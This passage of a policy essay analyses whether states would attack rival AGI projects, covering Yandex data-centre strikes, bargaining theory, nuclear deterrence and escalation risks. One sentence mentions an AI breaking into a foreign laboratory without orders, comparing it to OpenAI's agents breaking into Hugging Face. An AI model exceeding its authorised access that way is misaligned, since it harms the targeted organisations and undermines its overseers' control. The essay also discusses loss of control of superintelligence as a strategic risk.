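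Later in October, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. It did not say when they would restart, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, and its account lacks independent confirmation. If it is true, the strikes delayed Russian AI only by the time it takes to move and reinstall the machines, and estimates of the delay based on pictures of the buildings were badly wrong.

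Yandex had prepared backup sites before the attacks. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* reports that Russia's digital ministry helped the company find more, and discussed with the defence ministry how to protect data centres. Yandex plans to spread its infrastructure more widely, and some Russian firms have reportedly moved work abroad. Ukraine's government had already gone further, and Amazon holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organisations, which leaves less for Russia to destroy.

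### From a cloud centre to an AGI project

These repair times mostly measure how soon customer services such as taxi payments resumed, so they are a poor guide to how long an attack would delay an AGI project. A cloud company can restart a shop's website on almost any spare servers, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of matching chips with fast links between them, and few places in the world have that many idle. An AGI project might therefore take much longer to recover than Yandex's customers did.

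Yandex's AI machines are also tiny by current standards. Their combined peak speed implies that they contain fewer than 4,000 A100s, which could do about as much training as 1,100 H100s. The site at New Carlisle has enough power for several hundred thousand H100s. Moving three old supercomputers to new buildings within weeks is weak evidence that anyone could move a site of that size.

The war probably limited the damage to Yandex and slowed Amazon's recovery. After years of drone attacks, Yandex had reason to prepare for more. A peacetime project might be less ready, so a first strike could destroy more of it. Amazon had little reason to hurry back to Bahrain while Iran could hit it again, and its customers could go elsewhere. But a government that believed its survival depended on AGI would spend whatever it took to rebuild, and after the first strike it could do so undisturbed unless the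 attacker kept bombing.

Iran and Ukraine were also not trying to stop anyone from developing AI, so neither had to find every important site or know how close a project was to success. Each was already at war and added data centres to its targets. An attack on an American or Chinese project in peacetime would have to do enough damage to justify starting a conflict with a nuclear-armed state.

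## When a state would choose to attack first

Governments seldom attack a rival merely because they expect to win. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak state handed over 80% of what they would be fighting for, each would get what it could expect from a war, without the destruction.

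Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would do damage worth 10 to each side. The strong state can expect 70 from fighting and the weak state 10, so any deal that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

States sometimes fail to reach such deals because they disagree about who would win. If the weak state thinks it has an even chance, it will give up no more than 60, and the strong state won't accept less than 70. Each state knows more about its own forces and resolve than its rival does, and each has reason to bluff. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such misjudgements more likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes. A state might also enter a confrontation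 without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

Another possible reason is that the states can't divide the prize. Superintelligence might seem indivisible, since only one state can be first. Fearon thought this a weaker explanation, and Delaney agrees, because states usually have other things to trade and could even draw lots.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, matters more for AGI. It arises when a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year for ten years, and a war now would give all of it to the winner. State A has a 60% chance of winning, and the fighting would cost each side 100. A can expect 500 from the war and B 300, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 60 a year and B 40.

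But B is developing something that will cut A's chance of winning to 10% by next year. After that, A could expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so B could stop paying. B can promise to keep paying, but A will have no way to enforce the promise. In peace, A can count on at most 100, if B gives up the whole of the first year's income, while attacking now is worth 500.

State A may attack state B even if it is sure that B would never attack first, because A fears the terms it would have to accept once B was stronger. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued for fighting Russia before it finished rearming, which would take a few more years. Historians still dispute how much this argument influenced Germany's decision to go to war.

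Whether A attacks first depends on how quickly the balance of power shifts. If A's chance of winning fell only to 56% over the year and then stayed there, B would still have to make concessions to avoid a war, and the two could remain at peace. Rivals have time to renegotiate with a country that gets slightly better at AI each year, but they might not if it gets superintelligence in a few months.

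If the United States were close to building a superintelligence that Beijing believed would leave China defenceless, Washington might sincerely offer China a share of the benefits and promise never to interfere in its politics. But Beijing would have to trust both the current president and the next, with no leverage over either. The more powerful the system, the less Beijing could rely on such a promise. Concessions now, such as lower tariffs, would not make up for being permanently at another government's mercy.

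AGI differs from ordinary economic growth in that a state can decide not to build it. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that if a rival can see a state building up its power, the threat of a preventive war may be enough to stop the buildup. War becomes more likely when the rival can't tell whether a buildup is happening, as the United States could not with Iraq in 2003. The two countries could therefore escape the commitment problem by agreeing not to build superintelligence, but only if each could check that the other was complying. In a race with poor verification, neither could believe the other's promise to stop or its promise about how it would behave if it won.

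### A test for attacking first

Even a state that sees no acceptable bargain should attack only if the attack would do more good than harm. By its own reckoning, attacking looks worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *A* + *w* × *W*

Here *p* is the chance the state's leaders see of the rival gaining dominance if nobody interferes, *L* is what they would lose if that happened, and *s* is the share of that loss an attack would avert. *A* is what they would lose directly by attacking, *w* is how much the attack would raise the chance of a wider war, and *W* is what they would lose in that war.

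Let *L* and *W* both be 100, so that the leaders consider domination by the rival as bad as a wider war. Let *A* be 1 and *w* be 0.2. The expected loss from attacking is then 21.

| Believed chance of rival dominance (*p*) | Share of loss averted (*s*) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does attacking look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 21 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 21 | No |
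| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 21 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 21 | Yes |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that even leaders who are 80% sure that the rival will dominate them have no reason to attack if they think an attack would do little good. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which is one reason to expect a low *s* between them. An attack that causes only a short delay will also usually have a low *s*.

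The leaders have to estimate everything except perhaps *A*, so the decision depends on their beliefs. Suppose the best available evidence supports *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3. The gain is then 15, and the state should hold back. If its advisers overstate each figure by a third, the gain comes to about 27, and it attacks. Neither error alone would have led it to attack. An intelligence agency that exaggerates a rival's progress and an air force that exaggerates its own accuracy could together cause a war that neither would have recommended if it had known of the other's error.

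The test also favours small attacks. If *p* were 0.8, a covert operation that averted a tenth of the loss and added a 2% chance of a wider war would have an expected benefit of 8 and an expected harm of 3. Leaders could conclude that sabotage was worthwhile long before they would consider bombing. They would be wrong if they had underestimated *w*, which depends on how the other side responds.

The test compares attacking only with doing nothing, so an attack that passes may still be worse than another option. In the bottom row of the table, attacking has a net value of 19, while an agreement that averted 30% of the loss with no added risk of war would be worth 24.

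### The beliefs that make an attack most likely

In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They assume that rapid AI progress continues and ask how governments would react. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of preventive attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

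The shift in power corresponds to *p* and *L* in the test, the effectiveness of an attack to *s*, and its costs to *A*, *w* and *W*. Inevitability has a less obvious effect: it can reduce *w*, the amount by which attacking raises the chance of war. If a government thinks it has a 10% chance of war with its rival anyway, and that attacking would raise this to 30%, then *w* is 0.2. If it thinks the chance is already 70%, and that attacking would raise this to 75%, then *w* is only 0.05. With the other numbers unchanged, the cost of attacking falls from 21 to 6. A leader who has decided that war is coming can therefore persuade himself to start one on quite weak evidence about AI. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands by the stronger rival as a form of conflict, so a state might expect to suffer badly without expecting an invasion.

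According to the passage Clark quotes, the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state's lead will last. If they expect AGI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world.

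Burdette and Demelash judge from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. That seems reasonable, since leaders would have to hold several unusual beliefs at once and also expect to avoid a ruinous war. But the judgement is based on theory and scenarios, because nobody has seen how a state reacts when a rival is about to get AGI. Even a low probability of nuclear war can still deserve a good deal of attention.

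Their more surprising finding is that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. (A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the same approach.) One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI already knows the technology works, while a state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. The state with AGI might also think its new weapons or hacking tools had made an attack more effective and retaliation less dangerous. If the finding is right, Americans who worry about a Chinese attack on an American project should worry just as much that their own government would attack after the project succeeded.

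The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent. Some Americans wanted to use it before the Soviet Union caught up. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Truman had few bombs in the early years, and a war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army, so his restraint is weaker evidence of how a leader who expected to win with few losses would act.

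The American response to China's bomb programme better illustrates how beliefs matter. In 1963 President Kennedy was worried enough to have an envoy sound out Khrushchev about action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, and President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. The programme had advanced since 1963, but officials now expected less harm from it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

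### Would AGI overturn the nuclear balance?

Fearon similarly argues that getting AGI first would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or coerce it very far. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published in September 2025.

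Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make North Korea stop building them. Fearon argues that an economy transformed by AGI wouldn't help much either, because the weaker state could still threaten nuclear retaliation over anything it cared about enough.

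To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. The United States has fourteen submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and one is enough to destroy dozens of cities. Even if an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each submarine, at least one would survive in about 13% of attempts. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random.

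Fearon objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything physics allows. If that were true, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. People who want a universal ban reason similarly, but Fearon presents this as a reason to ask what superintelligence could not do.

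Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack in two ways. They reduce *L*, because a nuclear state can resist domination, and they increase *W*, because the rival can retaliate. If *L* were 20 instead of 100, the attacker would gain only 8 and lose 21, even in the most alarming case in the table.

The argument has limits, some of which Fearon points out himself. AGI might help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and China could benefit from better targeting in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. States might also expand their nuclear forces or put them on higher alert to restore their confidence. Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. The argument also does little to reassure a government that fears loss of control, because Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself, and such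 a system would have no capital city to threaten.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They say that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rule it out, but a leader planning an attack needs more than the possibility of an unimaginable weapon. The same uncertainty applies to the attack, since a state that fears an almost godlike AI can't be confident that attacking would stop it in time.

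Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume focuses more on what leaders believe. A government that thought its rival was about to manage a disarming first strike could attack even if such a strike were impossible. Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and apply them better, and bombing their data centres would destroy what it hoped to steal. It might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because they would so obviously be destructive. He worries more about smaller attacks, especially ones that a state thinks it can hide.

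### Whether racing makes it worse

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing creates three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They say the first two are familiar from earlier arms races. A race speeds up the automation of warfare, which leaves people less time to decide in a crisis. It also makes both sides less certain of the balance of power and more afraid that it is shifting. These fears could make states quick to attack even if, as Fearon believes, AGI could not produce a successful first strike.

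Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would deliberately start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. The first reason has weakened now that the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

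A race can leave the balance of power unchanged if both countries advance equally fast. But a lead of a given number of months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster, so the country behind has more to fear.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. She considers the period before AGI the most dangerous, when nobody knows what their rivals have, and thinks it would be better to get through it quickly. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that haste is already making companies cut corners on safety, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. Kreps has a good point about uncertainty, but her proposal requires countries to be both fast and open. Countries in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets, and fear of losing would push them to give up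 openness before speed.

Slowing down is not automatically safer. If the United States paused alone and China began to overtake it, American leaders would face the same commitment problem Chinese leaders face now. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research, which helps every country keep control of its AI. They also favour avoiding talk and policies that might provoke China into a race it does not yet seem set on.

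### Should people warn governments?

If leaders' beliefs drive the decision to attack, persuading them that AGI will be decisive could make war more likely. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They may hope to get officials to negotiate a halt by convincing them that the first country with superintelligence will rule the world, but that belief also gives officials a reason to bomb the other side.

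The rival also hears such warnings. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which he presumably meant to encourage Americans. A Chinese official who took it literally would raise his estimates of both *p* and *L*. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid overselling AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because AI companies attract investment by making the largest claims they can.

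The risk of preventive war is not a good reason to keep quiet about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency may reduce that risk, but it also leaves people unaware of the risk of losing control. If war and loss of control were equally bad, a warning that raised the risk of war by one percentage point would still be worth giving if it cut the risk of losing control by two points. A government that doesn't know of the danger won't regulate its companies or pay for safety research, and it has little reason to accept inspections.

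Officials may also find out anyway, and finding out late could be worse. Suppose a government ignores AI until its spies report that a rival's system has begun improving itself. It would then have weeks to decide, with no agreement to fall back on and no experience of judging such reports. A government that had taken the subject seriously for five years would have had time to start talks, learn which signs to look for and hear from people like Fearon. American officials became less alarmed about China's bomb by studying what it would change.

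People who warn leaders about superintelligence can reduce the risk of an attack by being precise about what they fear. A leader who hears that nobody, including his own government, knows how to control superintelligence has less reason to bomb one country than a leader who hears that China will rule the world if it builds it first. An honest briefing would also cover doubts about what an attack would achieve and about the evidence of a rival's progress.

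## How an attack could widen into war

A government that attacks a rival's AI project will usually intend a single limited strike. Whether the fighting stops there depends largely on the target, which may retaliate with other weapons, in another place, or against the wrong country.

### Stokes's ranking of the options

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It divides US-Chinese competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. An attack is most tempting in the two middle phases, when the country that is behind might still stop the leader or disable its system. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together.

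His options for stopping China run from diplomacy through espionage and cyberattack to bombing, which could come before or after China had AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or by hacking. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he thinks cyberattacks are safer because states already accept them, to some extent, as normal conduct short of war. States do accept spying and minor disruption, but they may not accept the destruction of a project on which a government thinks its survival depends. Bombing, he writes, would carry "the most escalation risk" and cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed with each other.

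None of the report's nine recommendations is to bomb China, although many readers learned of it from headlines that made bombing sound like its advice. The closest is the exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene. Others call for diplomatic channels with Beijing and better ways to track progress towards AGI. Wilkins and TechRadar also report that Stokes considers AGI inevitable, but he only assumes this for the sake of argument. Stokes does treat bombing as a possible option. He said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Officials might well decide against bombing after such an exercise, but Beijing could take it for a rehearsal of an attack.

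In China, Global Times stressed how close CNAS is to the American government. Its co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper thought Stokes's ideas might reach officials the same way. The Chinese portal China.com put the words "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. The main American criticism was similar. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might one day use them would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. The headline version even reached an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), which does not represent the OECD's official view.

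Dir.bg complains that the report does not consider how China would probably respond to bombing. The ranking depends on that response, because an option that provokes heavy retaliation is not mild.

### Five routes to a larger war

The most obvious way to retaliate is to hit the same kind of target. Ukraine did this in the autumn of 2026, when it struck Yandex within weeks of Russia's first attacks on Ukrainian data centres. China and the United States would find it harder to match each other's strikes. American aircraft can fly from Japan or Guam, but China has no bases near the American mainland, and its intercontinental missiles mainly carry nuclear warheads. An American radar operator who saw one heading for a data centre in Indiana could not tell that it carried conventional explosives. If China hit the bases in Japan instead, it would bring Japan into the war.

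China might therefore prefer to retaliate where it is stronger. A blockade of Taiwan would cut American companies off from most of the world's advanced chips, which could hurt them more than the loss of one large site. The blockade could also draw in the American navy.

Power grids are another possible target. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, such disruption might not be catastrophic, since no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine. But an attack on the grid could still lead to bombing. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post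 *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* points out that security officials already accept physical retaliation for some cyberattacks, and that people in AI policy tend to overlook this. The risk of such retaliation counts against treating cyber sabotage as a safely limited first step.

Attacks on satellites could bring nuclear weapons into the conflict. The American satellites that detect missile launches would warn of conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that a country might attack such satellites to win a conventional battle, and its opponent might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

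A cyber intrusion could cause the same mistake. Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that spies and saboteurs begin the same way, by getting into a network, hiding there and learning how it works. An owner who finds an intruder has to guess what they planned to do next. The danger grows as armed forces rely more on shared computing. David Deptula, a retired American general, expects data infrastructure to connect the Pentagon's long-range weapons, aircraft, space systems and missile defences (Fortune, 2026). If China's forces built something similar, hackers looking for an AI training run might enter a network that also carried military orders. Chinese officers who discovered them might fear that the hackers were about to cut their links to the nuclear forces.

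The target may also blame the wrong party. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, two Californian teenagers and an Israeli broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. States can also create this confusion on purpose. When Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted false clues in their software that pointed to North Korea.

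AI projects could lead governments to make this mistake in two further ways. First, a government that has heard threats of sabotage could easily mistake a run of ordinary breakdowns for an attack. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Second, an AI could break into a foreign laboratory without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If an American AI did this to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an American president who said that nobody had ordered it.

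Finally, the target may hurry because it expects another attack. Iraq put far more people and money into its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. An attacker that sees extra spending and new secrecy will probably conclude that the project has become more dangerous, and may attack again. The target also has a reason to skip safety tests to finish before the next strike, which would make loss of control more likely, and that may have been what the attacker originally feared.

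The table lists signs that each route had begun, with a less alarming explanation for each.

| Route | Early signs | Less alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation in kind | Drones and hackers probe the attacker's own data centres | Criminals and spies did this before the attack |
| Retaliation elsewhere | Ships gather near Taiwan, power companies find hostile software, satellites lose contact | An exercise planned months ago, old spying found late, a technical fault |
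| A misread intrusion | The target disperses its mobile missiles and sends submarines to sea | It is protecting them in case of another attack |
| Mistaken attribution | The target names a culprit before its investigators have had time to find one | It has good intelligence that it cannot publish |
| A target that speeds up | The government takes over chips, researchers stop publishing, companies drop safety tests | It is moving the project out of danger |

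Few of these signs would show whether a country was about to attack or only afraid of being attacked, because it would disperse its missiles in either case. If another government responded by putting its own forces on alert, it would confirm that country's fears.

### Two attacks on China that did not happen

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test. China had fought American troops in Korea ten years earlier and was still formally a Soviet ally, so a raid could have grown into a much larger war. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

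In 1963 Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action against China's nuclear program, and the United States lost its best chance of keeping the Soviet Union out of a war. In a State Department study in April 1964, Robert Johnson argued that bombing would delay the program by a few years at best, and that American intelligence might not know where all the important sites were. He thought the political damage and the military risks would be too great.

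On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites, but they left open the possibility of bombing them if the United States and China began fighting over something else. They also approached Moscow again, and the Soviet ambassador replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. The bomb that China tested a month later used uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium and had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, so a raid to prevent the test might have destroyed the wrong building.

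By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and faced threats from the Soviet Union. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri river and killed about thirty. The Soviet government wanted talks, but a Chinese telephone operator reportedly refused to put the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, through to Mao. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The American government said publicly that it would be deeply concerned by such an attack.

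Kosygin met the Chinese premier at Beijing airport on 11 September, and formal talks began in October. Michael Gerson concluded in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that the Soviet threats were mainly meant to force China to negotiate. Soviet leaders may also have seriously debated an attack. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister wanted a nuclear strike, while another senior officer warned that it would lead to a long war with an enormous country. Soviet leaders also could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon.

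The threats of 1969 led to talks without an attack, as people who favour deterrence by threats can point out. But the threats also led Chinese leaders to suspect, wrongly, that the Soviet negotiators' arrival would be cover for a surprise attack. In response, Mao and others left Beijing, and on 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces on alert, including the units with nuclear missiles.

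In both cases the state considering an attack first asked the other superpower, which gave no encouragement. Officials also had months to think, because bomb programmes move slowly and border disputes can wait. A government that believed a rival's AI was improving itself week by week might not feel it had time to ask anyone.

### Does nuclear deterrence still hold?

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib (2025) argue that most discussion of the AGI race gives too little weight to the most important question, which is whether nuclear deterrence survives. They think the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but that everyone is in danger if it doesn't, whoever wins.

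They are less sure than Fearon that deterrence will survive, but they too think submarines might stay hidden. They add that the weapons use old technology and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. Hackers might have more success against the systems that transmit launch orders.

Goldstein and Salib expect that a government that feared this might let more people order a launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless somebody regularly stops it. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that everyone would fear the effects on the climate. No missile defence could prevent such a detonation. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

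Delegating nuclear launch authority to more officers, or automating launches, would make an attack on an AI project more dangerous. A misread intrusion is more likely to lead to a launch when a dozen officers can order one than when a single well-informed leader must approve it. An automated system might launch because a cyberattack had interrupted a signal it relies on.

Goldstein and Salib, like Fearon, expect nuclear weapons to protect a country's own territory better than its interests elsewhere. American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. A country with AGI might therefore fight and win many more proxy wars without much increasing the risk of nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

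A raid on a data centre falls between an invasion and a distant proxy war, since it strikes the target's territory but does not threaten to occupy it. The attacker would probably call the raid a limited measure, but if it believes AGI will decide who rules the world, it can hardly expect the target to treat losing its AGI project as a minor setback. A target that shares that belief may see the raid as a threat to its existence.

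### What exercises and models show

Exercises can show how people react to a crisis, though the evidence so far is thin. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out an AGI race set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the two sides were soon on the brink of war.

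The American team's decision is some evidence of how such people think under pressure. The move towards war is weaker evidence, because the moderator raised the odds. Outside the game, years of American chip controls have not led China to invade Taiwan.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are designed differently. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario combines an acute crisis for American security with a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated national security adviser leads the participants through the implications, much as a president would be advised. Because the exercises simulate a meeting in Washington, they should be good at finding gaps in American plans, but they are a weaker guide to what Beijing would do.

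The most informative exercise on misread intrusions was a nuclear crisis game with 580 players, which did not involve AGI. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The game varied whether teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own system had a weakness. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but weaknesses did encourage them to delegate or automate launch decisions, which is what Goldstein and Salib fear governments would do. Teams that trusted their hacking tools were the greater danger, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

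These results make panic seem a little less likely, but they suggest that overconfidence is a danger. AGI could add to that danger if it gave a government hacking tools that seemed certain to work. As in any such game, the players knew that nobody would die, so they may have acted differently than they would in a real crisis.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is bleaker. Its mathematical model treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Later versions of the model add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which usually help players cooperate. But the result depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows the real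 ones.

### The risk from one attack and from many

An event tree breaks a risk into steps and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a state attacks an AI project in a nuclear-armed country. Using numbers chosen only for illustration, the chance of retaliation is 0.8, the chance that retaliation leads to a sustained war is 0.25, and the chance that such a war involves nuclear weapons is 0.1.

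| Outcome of one attack | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| Retaliation without a sustained war | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |
| Sustained war without nuclear weapons | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 | 18% |
| Nuclear use | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 | 2% |

With these numbers, an official who promised that the attack would not lead to a sustained war would be right four times out of five, but the attack would still carry a one in fifty chance of nuclear war.

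Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal objected in 2023 that bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country might be more likely to cause a nuclear war than to prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose that one attack would raise the risk of nuclear war by two percentage points and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would expect the attack to lower it by half a percentage point, while somebody who puts it at 90% would expect a reduction of nine points.

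Yudkowsky can also answer that the two disasters are not equally bad, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If extinction is ten times as bad, the attack is worth its nuclear risk to anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 2%. If the two are equally bad, that threshold is 20%. (Both figures ignore the 18% chance of a conventional war.)

The critics have a better argument that does not depend on these estimates, which is that they doubt the threat or the attack would reduce the danger from AI. If China gave the United States six months to ban AI research or face airstrikes, Washington would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further demands. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. The critics add that a world frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war would have gentler options, such as spending vastly more on safety research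 and cutting violators off from chips. Yudkowsky could reply that his coalition would close its own projects too, so the demand would not be one-sided, and that he wants force only when gentler measures fail. Those terms make compliance more likely, but they do not solve the problem of a nuclear power that refuses anyway.

Enforcing a ban could take many attacks, and the risk accumulates. If each attack carries a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use over five attacks is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). The chance of at least one sustained war over the same five attacks is 67%. Ten attacks, one every two years for twenty years, would bring the nuclear risk to 18%. Keeping that risk below 1% would require a risk of about 0.1% per attack, a twentieth of the figure in the table.

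A coalition enforcing a permanent ban could never be sure that an attack was its last, because destroyed sites can be rebuilt and more countries become able to break the ban as training gets cheaper. If the coalition bombs one violator and then spares another, its threat becomes less credible, so it will feel pressure to keep attacking.

The simple calculation assumes that one attack does not change the risk from the next. But each attack might add to the target's anger and embarrass leaders who had held back. If the chance that retaliation leads to war rose by five percentage points with each attack, from 25% to 45%, the nuclear risk over five attacks would be about 13%. Both sides might instead learn to keep their exchanges limited. If the chance of war halved with each attack, the total nuclear risk would be about 4%, and more than half of it would come from the first attack.

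Who the violators are matters more than the number of attacks. Five raids on countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally would carry far less nuclear risk than raids on nuclear powers, though they would still kill people and could start conventional wars. The number of attacks also depends on how well the ban works. If the first raid convinced every other government to comply, the coalition would not need to carry out another. It has the most reason to expect this result when the violator is a weak state, and the least when the violator is a nuclear power that can rebuild and retaliate.

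## Ways to reduce the pressure to attack

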